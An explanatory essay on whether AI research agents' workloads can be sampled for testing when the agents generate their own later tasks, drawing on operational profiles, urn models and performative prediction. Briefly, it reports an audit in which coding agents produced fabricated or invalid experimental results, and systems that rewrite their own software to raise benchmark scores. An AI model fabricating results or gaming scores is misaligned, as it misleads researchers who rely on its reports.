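# Can the workload of AI research agents be sampled when the agents create their own later tasks?

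## What a sample of tasks can and cannot show about later work

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out machine-learning research tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, over many steps. Before a laboratory relies on such an agent, it can test the agent on a set of tasks and count the failures. The count helps predict later performance only to the extent that the later tasks resemble the tested ones. They may not, because a research agent's later tasks are about code it wrote, results it produced and models it helped train.

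### A day's work, and the terms for describing it

In a simple case, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program autoresearch sets an agent to improve the script that trains a small language model. The agent reads the current code, forms a hypothesis, edits the script and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then checks the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. If a run crashes, the agent either fixes the bug or moves on. At most 288 such runs fit in a day. Each edit the agent keeps changes the script it works on next, so its tasks in the afternoon depend on what it did in the morning.

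The *workload* of AI research agents is the stream of tasks that people give them or that they create for themselves. The *task distribution* is the probability of each kind of task in the workload at a given time, such as 80% debugging and 20% experiment design. A workload is *stationary* if its task distribution does not change over time. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the tasks used to train or test a system and the tasks it receives later.

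A sequence of tasks is *exchangeable* if its joint probability is the same in any order. This is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a team picks a codebase at random, tidy or messy, and draws a whole week's tasks from it. A hard task on Monday then makes a hard task on Tuesday more likely, so the tasks are not independent, but every ordering of them is equally probable. A workload can be stationary without being exchangeable. If a debugging task usually follows a design task, the share of each may stay constant for years while some orders remain much more likely than others.

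Whether a workload shifts can depend on how we choose to define a task. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, compares ten systems that automate research or software development and finds that all ten keep their task distribution fixed to a benchmark. Akhbari counts a whole benchmark problem as one task. By that definition, autoresearch has a single task, to lower the loss, and its workload doesn't shift. If each edit or bug counts as a task, a day of autoresearch contains hundreds of tasks, and the agent's own results determine most of them.

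### Testing by operational profile

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models, since the same program can fail often for one user and hardly ever for another. Their standard remedy, which John Musa described in a 1993 article in *IEEE Software*, is to draw test cases from an *operational profile*, a list of the ways a system will be used and the frequency of each. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of the profile for a telephone service called Fone Follower, in which answered voice calls without a pager have probability 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15. Lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology set out the procedure. Testers identify the operations and their relative frequencies, write automated tests with a verifier that checks each result, and run the tests in random order at frequencies that match the profile.

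The proportions matter because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years on average. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A test set full of hard or strange cases is good for finding bugs, but its failure count does not estimate how often the system will fail in use. Zhao places many AI benchmarks closer to bug-finding than to estimating that rate.

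*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure, where each task is drawn independently from one operational profile. This definition assumes a stationary workload. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to systems of several cooperating agents in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. They study a pipeline that extracts chemical hazard statements, and Zhao studies a customer-support service. Neither case involves research agents, so applying the method to them is an inference, and it requires that someone can sort the agents' work into kinds and count how often each occurs.

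### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that an agent fails each task with probability p and that testers draw n tasks independently. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on what to conclude when nothing has gone wrong so far.

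After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. An agent that fails at that rate still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in its next 100 tasks, and a 95% chance in its next 1,000.

The derivation assumes, among other things, that every task either succeeds or fails and that the judge of each outcome is accurate. If the judge misses half of all failures, 1,000 tests with no detected failures support a limit of only 0.6%. Research results are hard to judge. Akhbari cites an audit from the MLR-Bench benchmark that found fabricated or invalid experimental results in 8 of 10 tasks done by coding agents. Even an accurate score can become less reliable with repeated use. VentureBeat quoted a researcher who asked whether so many autoresearch experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. An agent that keeps whichever edits score best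 on the same held-out text will eventually keep some that improve results only on that text.

A further assumption is that test results are independent, and running many tests does not guarantee this. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine chemical substances ten times each to three models and obtained 267 usable results. They put the effective sample size between 9 and 267 because repeated runs on one substance are not separate evidence. For a single system with no recorded failures, those two sample sizes would give upper limits on the failure rate of about 28% and 1.1%. Research agents that work in one codebase can have the same problem, since a single misleading comment or broken utility function can affect dozens of their tasks.

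The bound also requires p to stay constant, so the tested system must stay the same. Zhao counts the prompts, retrieval and filters around a model as part of the system, along with the model's weights. Some research agents do not meet this condition even when nobody retrains them. Engram, one of the systems in Akhbari's comparison, keeps a digest of past attempts, insights and failed strategies for later agents to read, so a later agent starts with information an earlier one lacked.

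Finally, the later tasks must come from the same distribution as the tests. A weaker result holds without independence, provided that the n tests and the next task are exchangeable. In that case, "n successes, then one failure" is exactly as probable as each of the n other orders with a single failure. Only one of these n + 1 outcomes can occur, so each has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). Before testing begins, the chance that an agent will pass 1,000 tests and then fail the next task is therefore below 0.1%. The argument requires no assumption about how difficulty varies, but it fails if the next task comes from a workload that has changed since the tests.

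### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are debugging, which it fails 1% of the time, and 20% are experiment design, which it fails 10% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If the mix shifts to 40% debugging and 60% design, the overall rate rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task.

A tester can correct for this without running new tests. *Reweighting* means multiplying the measured failure rate of each kind of task by its new share of the workload and adding the results. Tunctürk and colleagues use this weighted sum to combine failure rates across kinds of demand, and they choose the kinds so that the tasks within each are exchangeable with respect to difficulty. In an example that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so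 its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed proportions of the two.

The corrected figure is less precise than the original. If testers drew 1,000 tasks at the old proportions, they ran 800 debugging tests and only 200 design tests. The standard error of the overall rate grows from about 0.5 percentage points under the old mix to 1.3 under the new one, because most of the weight now falls on the 200 design tests. Precision also drops when no test fails. A thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall failure rate under the old mix, but 200 design tests without a failure put an upper bound of only 1.5% on the failure rate for design.

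Reweighting also requires estimating the new mix from a log of recent tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues put the expected share of each kind of task between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where M is the number of logged tasks, m is the number of that kind, and s is the weight given to prior belief. If s = 2 and six of ten logged tasks are design tasks, the expected share of design tasks is between 50% and 67%, which puts the overall failure rate between 5.5% and 7.0%. These ranges leave out ordinary sampling error, which is large for ten tasks. A longer log narrows the ranges and reduces the sampling error, but if the mix is changing, the oldest entries no longer reflect it.

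Reweighting cannot correct for two kinds of change. First, the failure rate of a familiar kind of task may change. If debugging came to fail 5% of the time as the codebase grew, the true overall failure rate would be 8.0%, but the reweighted estimate would remain at 6.4%. Second, a new kind of task may appear. Suppose the agents begin to select training data for the next model, and this takes up 10% of their work while the older kinds shrink in proportion. No test has measured the failure rate of data selection, so it could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the overall rate could be anything from 5.8% to 15.8%.

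| Situation | Debugging (share × failure rate) | Experiment design | New kind | True overall rate | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At testing | 80% × 1% | 20% × 10% | none | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Mix moves | 40% × 1% | 60% × 10% | none | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Mix moves, debugging gets harder | 40% × 5% | 60% × 10% | none | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Mix moves, new kind appears | 36% × 1% | 54% × 10% | 10% × unknown | 5.8% to 15.8% | not available |

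Statisticians make much the same distinctions for prediction models in general. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a loss of performance into three parts: a larger share of hard examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between an example's features and its outcome, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. Reweighting addresses the first part, but the other two call for new data.

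It may be hard to tell which change has taken place, because a kind of task can keep its name while its content changes. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A log that recorded only "question answering" would have shown no shift. Finer categories would catch more of these changes, but each would contain fewer tests.

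### Three causes of shift

Some shifts in the workload have outside causes. A software library may change its interface, a new dataset may come out, or a laboratory may buy more computing power and run more experiments. These would happen whether or not the laboratory used the agent, so testers can watch for them and sample the new tasks as they arrive.

Other shifts come from people's choices about what to delegate. A manager who sees that the agent fails only 1% of its debugging tasks may give it more experiment design. Because the manager makes this decision, the laboratory can delay the handover until it has tested the agent on the new work. Such choices can change failure rates as well as the mix of tasks. If researchers used to keep the hardest design problems for themselves and now give them to the agent, the old 10% failure rate for design no longer applies.

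*Self-induced distribution shift* is a change in the distribution of a system's tasks caused by the system's own outputs. For example, an agent may write a module that later agents must debug, or report a result that leads to ten follow-up experiments. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor that then builds the next. Akhbari points out that each step's output is the next step's input, so the process changes its own task distribution at every step.

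This last cause creates a difficulty for testing that the others do not, because tests before deployment draw on a workload that the agent has not yet influenced. Two candidate agents may also produce different workloads, so that no single sample of tasks represents both. Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, studies models whose deployment changes the data they receive.

One day's log may reflect all of these causes together. The move from 80/20 to 40/60 could have come from new hardware that made experiments cheaper, a manager delegating more design, or the agent having already fixed most of the bugs. A count of tasks by kind would be the same in each case, so a laboratory would also have to record who or what created each task to separate the causes. Only measurement can show how fast the mix changes in practice.

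There are three main views on testing research agents that create their own later tasks. The first is that nobody can sample their workload in advance, because the agents' own outputs will determine which tasks exist. The second is that the agents and their workload settle into a steady pattern, after which a sample of tasks is again a fair guide to later ones. The third is that useful guarantees do not need a stable workload, because some methods limit errors or harm whatever tasks arrive.

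## The case that the workload cannot be sampled in advance

To sample a workload, a tester needs tasks to draw from, but most of a research agent's later tasks do not exist before a laboratory deploys the agent. Testers can draw on last month's log or a record of human researchers' work, but the agent's workload may differ from both.

The argument is strongest when it combines two claims. First, chance events early in a run can set the mix of tasks for the rest of it, so the same agent may produce different workloads if it is run twice. Second, the work keeps creating new kinds of tasks that nobody could have tested beforehand. Both claims start from how finished work leads to new tasks.

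### How finished work turns into new tasks

Suppose an agent is asked to speed up the loading of training data. It writes a module that stores processed batches on disk and merges it after the tests pass. Later, another agent changes the preprocessing and finds that the module still returns the old batches. That agent now has a debugging task that would not exist without the module. It fixes the bug by giving each stored file a version number, and a third agent, which has to run the training on two machines, must then make the version numbers agree. If the first agent had loaded several batches in parallel instead, the same request would have led to bugs about timing.

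Some published systems are designed so that the results of earlier tasks shape later ones. AIRA2, one of the ten systems that Akhbari compares, keeps a database of scored solutions to a machine-learning problem. Each new worker receives one earlier solution to improve or, about 15% of the time, two to combine, and the system favours solutions with high scores. The workers differ only in the solutions they receive. When one finishes, its result goes into the database and can become the starting point of another worker's task. In EvoX, another of the ten, a language model also rewrites the rule for choosing which earlier solution to change and how to change it, so the way one task leads to the next can change as the system runs.

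Experimental results also create tasks. Suppose an agent tries a new learning-rate schedule and the loss falls sharply. It will probably repeat the run with other random seeds, try a larger model, and remove parts of the schedule to see which ones mattered. If the loss had not changed, the agent would have dropped the idea and none of these tasks would exist. If the drop was due to a lucky seed, the agent would still create the same follow-up tasks, so its mistakes also shape its workload.

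AI Scientist-v2, which takes a research topic to a finished manuscript, runs its experiments in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main research agenda, and ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. In each stage it branches into many experiments, drops the weak ones, and uses the best as the starting point for the next stage, so what it ablates at the end depends on which earlier experiments did best. In Engram, the notes that agents leave for later agents include recommended next steps. Akhbari reports that removing these notes hurt performance more than removing the full archive of code, scores and logs.

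The two routes also affect each other, since agents use results to choose which code to merge, and bugs in merged code alter later results. A third route is through successors, the models that agents help build and that then take over their work. Part of that route already exists. In *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, Cai and Behl (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write machine-learning tasks for training smaller research agents. GPT-5 proposed tasks on 1,000 topics, wrote the starter code and attempted each task itself. The pipeline sent errors back for repair and discarded any task that still failed after a set number of attempts, which left about 500. A different model would probably have left a different set of tasks. Cai and Behl acknowledge that the training data excludes tasks GPT-5 could not solve.

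### The task distribution as something a system can change

Akhbari's notation treats tasks as a variable, while most evaluation research treats them as given. It describes a research problem by seven components: the possible tasks, the possible solutions, the measurable features of a task, the true quality of a solution, a rule for combining several quality scores into one, a budget, and the task distribution, D. A separate list describes the system, including its agents, tools, memory and evaluator. In ordinary benchmarking, researchers keep D fixed and vary the system. Because the notation includes D as a component, it can also describe a system that changes D.

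Akhbari's main example is recursive self-improvement. In it, a task is a complete AI system (a model's weights and the software around them), and a solution is the successor that becomes the next task. A sample drawn at one step therefore describes only that step. The sample is also difficult to score, because a successor's true quality is how much better it is at producing its own successor, and researchers can assess that only over a long horizon.

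All ten systems keep D fixed. Outside them, Akhbari names POET, a program that predates the era of language models and evolved new environments together with the agents that had to solve them. The more recent Autodata creates its own tasks at a chosen difficulty but tunes only the model that solves them, so Akhbari counts it as a partial case. Some systems rewrite their own surrounding software and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score.

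So few systems change D that the problem does not appear to be a general feature of today's research agents, but this evidence is limited. The changing starting points inside AIRA2 do not count as a change in D because they all belong to one benchmark problem. The classification also relies on each system's own description. Researchers who publish a system have a reason to hold the problems fixed, since they could not otherwise compare scores, but a laboratory that uses agents for its own research does not have this reason.

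### Feedback loops in earlier systems

This circularity also occurs in ordinary machine-learning products. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) observes that live systems often end up influencing their own behaviour if they update over time. It uses the term "analysis debt" for the resulting difficulty of predicting what a model will do before it is released.

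A model in a direct feedback loop influences which data it will later learn from, while two systems in a hidden feedback loop influence each other through their effects on the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes what users click, which changes how the second behaves. Sculley and colleagues add that two investment firms' stock-market models can affect each other in the same way, even though nobody connected them. Such loops are harder to notice when they act gradually.

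Research agents could form both direct and hidden feedback loops, though Sculley and colleagues did not have such agents in mind. An agent that chooses its next experiment based on its last result is in a direct loop. A hidden loop could arise if one team's agents maintain an evaluation script and another team's agents tune their models to it. Both teams' tasks would then change without either team knowing why.

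Sculley and colleagues suggest isolating some data from the model's influence as one remedy. For research agents, that would mean setting aside a group of tasks that no agent's output can affect. These tasks would remain a fair sample of the original work, but they would provide little information about the tasks the agents had created since.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses mathematically how far a feedback loop can go. Its model has one police officer, two areas and an urn with a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Because the officer records crimes only in the area visited, a visit can add to that area's recorded crimes, which makes later visits there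 more likely.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to each is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the share of visits to the second area approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, reducing the weight of old records by 1% a day. The simulation ended up sending all officers to the district with the higher crime rate, whereas patrols in proportion to the underlying crime rates would have sent 56.7% of them there.

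The 10% and 11% result is a limit, and the process can take a very long time to get close to it. On average, the number of balls for the second area grows as the 1.1th power of the number for the first. If the two numbers start equal, the second area gets 90% of the visits only after the number of balls for the first area has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If a visit to the second area were twice as likely to add a ball as a visit to the first, that factor would be only nine. By analogy, a kind of research task that creates slightly more follow-up work than another would not take over a real workload, but one that creates twice as much could do so quickly.

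Ensign and colleagues found a correction for the policing loop. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other area. The urn then converges to the true ratio of crime rates. The correction works because, in the model, each area has a crime rate that does not depend on the patrols. Debugging has no true share of a research workload apart from the debugging tasks that actually arise, so discarding log entries would not recover one.

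### An urn with two kinds of task

A simpler urn shows how this sort of feedback affects testing. George Pólya introduced it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. The urn papers do not discuss research agents, so applying them here is an analogy.

An urn starts with two balls, one for debugging and one for experiment design. At each step, the agent draws a ball at random, does a task of that kind, and returns the ball with one more of the same kind to represent follow-up work. As Robin Pemantle explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share of each kind approaches a random limit, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a run is as likely to settle near 5% debugging as near 50% or 95%.

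The same agent can start two runs from the same point and end up with different overall failure rates. At the earlier failure rates of 1% for debugging and 10% for design, a run that settles at 90% debugging will fail 1.9% of its tasks, while a run that settles at 10% debugging will fail 9.1%.

The draws are nevertheless exchangeable. Consider the three orders in which an agent can do two debugging tasks and one design task:

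debugging, debugging, design: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

debugging, design, debugging: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

design, debugging, debugging: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

*Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) applies de Finetti's theorem, a standard result about exchangeable sequences, to conclude that the draws behave as if one share had been picked at random at the start and each task were then drawn independently at that share.

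The early log of a run therefore predicts the rest of that run. If 70 of the first 100 tasks were debugging, the next task has a 71/102, or about 70%, chance of being debugging, and the long-run share of debugging lies between about 60% and 78% with 95% probability. The log does not help predict a second run started from the same two balls, because that run's share can still settle anywhere between 0 and 1. A pilot run of 10,000 tasks would determine its own long-run share to within about one percentage point, but it would count as a single observation of how runs turn out. The repeated tests on nine chemical substances had the same weakness.

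This urn exaggerates the effect, partly because it starts nearly empty, so the first few draws strongly influence the final mix. If it started with 50 balls of each kind, 95% of runs would settle between about 40% and 60% debugging. Agents that join a mature project with a long backlog of tasks set by people are probably closer to that case.

The urn also assumes that each kind of task leads only to more of the same kind. Suppose instead that, on average, a debugging task adds 0.8 of a debugging ball and 0.2 of a design ball, and a design task adds half a ball of each. By a theorem of Henrik Renlund's that Ensign and colleagues use, the debugging share then tends to 5/7, about 71%, in every run, so the long-run mix is predictable even though each step depends on the workload's history. Real research probably has some of this mixing, since fixing a bug often prompts a new experiment and new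 experiments bring new bugs.

### An urn that gains new kinds of task

Pólya's urn never gains a new colour. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) lets the urn gain new colours to model how one new thing leads to another. It uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists, which grows whenever someone takes such a step.

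The urn starts with N₀ balls of different colours. At each step, we draw a ball and return it with ρ extra copies. If its colour has never been drawn before, we also add ν + 1 balls in colours not yet in the urn. In a research workload, the copies would stand for more work of a familiar kind, and the new colours for kinds of task that become possible only after someone has done an earlier one, such as debugging a cache after an agent has written it.

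The parameter ρ measures how strongly old kinds of work reinforce themselves, and ν measures how much each novelty opens up. Suppose that D colours have come up in n draws. Each novelty used up one unseen colour and added ν + 1, so the urn now holds N₀ + νD balls in colours that have never come up. The chance that the next draw is new is that number divided by the total number of balls:

(N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρn)

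If ν is smaller than ρ, D becomes small compared with n, and the chance is roughly νD/ρn. The number of colours then grows in proportion to n^(ν/ρ). *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) also covers the other two cases. If ν equals ρ, the number of colours grows as n/log n, so new ones become rarer very slowly. If ν is larger than ρ, a constant fraction of draws, (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), is new however long the process continues.

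With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, the number of kinds grows as √n, where n is the number of tasks. With ν = 2 and ρ = 1, one task in three is of a new kind, however many tasks have come before. The table compares the two cases, ignoring N₀ and taking the number of kinds in the first to be exactly √n.

| | ν = 1, ρ = 2 | ν = 2, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen after 100 tasks | 10 | about 33 |
| Kinds seen after 10,000 tasks | 100 | about 3,333 |
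| Chance that the next task is new, after 100 tasks | about 5% | 33% |
| Chance that the next task is new, after 10,000 tasks | about 0.5% | 33% |
| Share of tasks around number 10,000 that belong to kinds seen in the first 100 | about 88% | about 7% |

The last row matters most for testing. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent on every kind of task that came up in the first 100 tasks. Under square-root growth, the rate of new kinds falls tenfold between task 100 and task 10,000, and the tested kinds still make up most of the work. Under constant novelty, the tested kinds are only a tiny share of the work by task 10,000, although the agent has never stopped doing them.

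Tria and colleagues tested their model on words in texts, edits to Wikipedia pages, tags on websites and songs that people played online. In all four, the number of distinct items grew more slowly than the length of the record, as in the first column, rather than at the constant rate in the second. In a large collection of books the exponent was about 0.44, close to the 0.5 of a square root. These are records of human activity, and many of the items existed before a given person came across them. A research agent that writes new software might produce novelties faster. A laboratory could find out by plotting the number of distinct kinds of task in its own log against the total number of tasks. The curve would level off if the list of kinds were fixed, keep rising but more and more slowly under square-root growth, and become a straight line under constant novelty.

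Even when novelty slows, runs can differ widely. The 2018 paper simulated 100 runs of a million draws for each of several models. When ν was smaller than ρ, the standard deviation of the number of colours grew in proportion to the average, so longer runs of this urn do not become more alike in relative terms. For independent draws from a fixed list, the standard deviation grows only as the square root of the average.

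### How much sampling survives

The main objection to the argument is that path dependence alone does not prevent sampling within a run. Without knowing on the first day which workload it will get, a laboratory can supervise the agents closely at first, log their tasks as they arrive and use the log to predict the rest. In Pólya's urn this works because the draws are exchangeable. Testers who know the failure rate for every kind of task can also set an upper limit on the overall failure rate before the run begins. In the example with debugging and design, the overall rate cannot exceed 10%, whatever the mix of the two.

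Slowing novelty does not necessarily prevent sampling either. The urn with new colours is not exchangeable in general, but Tria and colleagues describe a variant that is. A drawn ball returns with fewer copies when its colour is new, so every draw adds the same number of balls. The result is a well-known process in statistics, the Poisson–Dirichlet process, and *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) restates the equivalence. In this process, the chance that the next task is of a new kind is

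(θ + αD) / (θ + n)

where α is ν/ρ and θ is N₀/ρ. With α = 1/2, θ = 1 and 100 kinds in a log of 10,000 tasks, the chance is 51/10,001, or about 0.5%. Because order does not matter, every later task has the same 0.5% chance of belonging to a kind that is missing from the log. Even if the agent failed every one of those tasks, they would add on average only about half a percentage point to its failure rate.

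Real data depart from this model because related items cluster in time. When Tria and colleagues shuffled their four data sets at random, the clustering weakened, whereas shuffling an exchangeable sequence would have made no systematic difference. If research tasks also cluster, a month with no new kinds of task in the log is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because one new kind may bring a burst of others. Draws from the urns are also random, which would misdescribe an agent with some reason to steer its own tasks.

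The objection fails if new kinds of task appear at a constant rate, because the exchangeable variant requires ρ to be at least ν + 1, which rules out a constant rate. We could still learn from a log that a third of all tasks are new, but most of the kinds of task in next year's work would not be in it. The agent's past record on unfamiliar tasks would be a guide to its future performance on them only if the next ones were no harder than the last, and nothing in the model ensures that.

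How often a new kind of task appears depends on how finely the laboratory sorts its tasks. Almost any workload keeps producing new kinds if every distinct edit counts as one, but none does if there are only two broad categories. Even a steady stream of new kinds makes sampling unreliable only if the agent's failure rate on them differs from its rate on the kinds already tested.

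## The case that the workload settles enough to be sampled

In the urn models, the agent stays the same while its backlog changes. But laboratories also retrain their agents, often on logs of the agents' own work, and each new version changes the workload again. Testers can still sample the workload like any other stationary one if each retraining changes it less than the one before, because the changes then shrink towards zero.

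Performative prediction gives conditions under which this kind of feedback settles. Its standard examples are banks, schools and navigation apps, so applying it to research agents is an inference.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank expects a default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road after a concert. So many drivers then take that road that it is no longer the fastest.

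Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The *distribution map* D is the function from a deployed model to the data distribution that its deployment brings about. For research agents, θ would be a version of the agent and D(θ) the workload that this version creates. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

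A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would beat it on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives back the same model, so the workload stops changing. Sampling therefore depends on stability, and the model does not also have to be *performatively optimal*, which would mean that no other model has a lower performative risk.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the stable model and the optimal model can differ. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX that some event will happen. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, so a higher prediction makes the event more likely. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X is 1, it predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3. When X is 1, it predicts 83.3%,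 but the event happens 76.7% of the time. Its squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes easier to predict.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one only has to retrain a model on its own data and see whether it changes. Confirming that a model is optimal would require comparing it with every other model, each tested on the data it would produce.

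### When retraining converges

Retraining here means finding the model with the lowest average loss on the data the current model produced, deploying it, and repeating. Whether this converges depends on three numbers.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, their data distributions are at most ε apart. Perdomo and colleagues measure the gap between distributions with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

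The other two numbers describe the loss. The *smoothness* β is the most that the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change when the data point or the model moves by 1. The *strong convexity* γ is the smallest curvature of the loss. When the curvature is high, a small shift in the data cannot move the minimum far.

The theorem combines two limits. Changing the deployed model by 1 moves the data by at most ε, and moving the data by 1 moves the best model by at most β/γ. Two models a distance of 1 apart therefore lead, after one retraining, to models at most

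ρ = εβ/γ

apart. If ρ is below 1, every retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least that factor, and the process converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

In the simplest case, every data point z equals 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error (z − θ)². This loss is smallest at θ = z, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Both β and γ equal 2, so ρ = ε.

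| Retrainings | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1 | θ when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, each step is half the size of the last and θ approaches 2, the stable model. With ε = 1, there is no stable model. With ε = 1.2, the stable model is −5, but retraining moves θ away from it because each step is 1.2 times the size of the last.

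Even when ρ is below 1, its value greatly affects how long the workload takes to settle. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes 7 retrainings if ρ is 0.5 and 90 if ρ is 0.95. In the second case, a laboratory that retrained its agents every month would need seven and a half years, and it would surely have replaced them by then.

Some systems settle even though they break the condition that guarantees convergence. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. The constants they report guarantee convergence only if ε is below about 0.03. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) extended the same simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, and retraining converged with ε at 1 and at 25.

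Research agents are neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map on a network's predictions, so two networks with different weights but identical predictions lead to the same data. The equivalent for a research agent would be the code and results it produces, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between two agents' outputs.

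### Workloads with a memory

In the basic theory, the data depend only on the current model, so deploying the same model in March and in September produces the same distribution. If research workloads behaved this way, a laboratory could make its workload stationary by not changing the agent. But a codebase keeps the work of every earlier version of the agent, so a new agent inherits tasks it did not create.

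Brown and colleagues let the next data distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. Their sensitivity ε limits both effects, and their condition for convergence is stricter:

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

With squared loss, ε must be below 1/2 instead of below 1. In their example, the next data point is 1 + ε × (current data point) + ε × (model). Suppose ε is 0.6 and the data start at 1. Retraining after every round gives models at 1, 2.2 and 3.64, the same diverging sequence as in the last column of the table. Without memory, retraining with the same ε would have converged.

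If the laboratory freezes the model at 1 instead, the data move to 2.2, 2.92 and 3.35 and approach 4. Brown and colleagues show that whenever ε is below 1, the data under a frozen model converge to the same distribution from any starting distribution. But if the laboratory then retrains on the settled data and freezes the new model at 4, the data settle at 8.5, and after another retraining they settle at 15.25. Testers can sample each version's settled workload, but the workload shifts further with each retraining, so each sample is a worse guide to the next version's workload than the previous sample was.

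If ε is below 1, the influence of the past fades. The case for sampling therefore conflicts with Pólya's urn, in which early draws permanently fix the mix. The modified urn, whose mix tends to 5/7 debugging in every run, behaves more like a system in which the past fades. For a research workload, the question is whether an unusual month, such as one spent almost entirely on debugging, still affects the mix of tasks a year later.

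Memory that lasts for a fixed time is less of a problem. Brown and colleagues also analyse a case in which one group of people responds to the current model, another to the previous one, a third to the one before that, and so on. Retraining then converges under the original condition that ρ is below 1. Bugs that surface one or two versions after an agent wrote them would similarly make the workload depend on earlier versions. In their loan simulation with three such groups, the model also reached high accuracy well before it stopped changing, except at the highest sensitivity. This helps the case for sampling, because a failure rate may become steady while the details of the workload are still changing.

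### Drift from outside

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds outside causes of change to the theory. It models the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from an outside source and the rest responds to the deployed model. The outside source can change over time, and the stable model changes with it.

The outside share weakens the feedback, so each retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ. In the one-number case, retraining diverged at ε = 1.2. If half of the data now comes from outside at a value p, each retraining sets θ to the new average of the data, 0.5 × (1 + 1.2θ) + 0.5p. The factor is now 0.6, so retraining converges to 1.25 if p stays at 0 and to 3.75 if p stays at 2.

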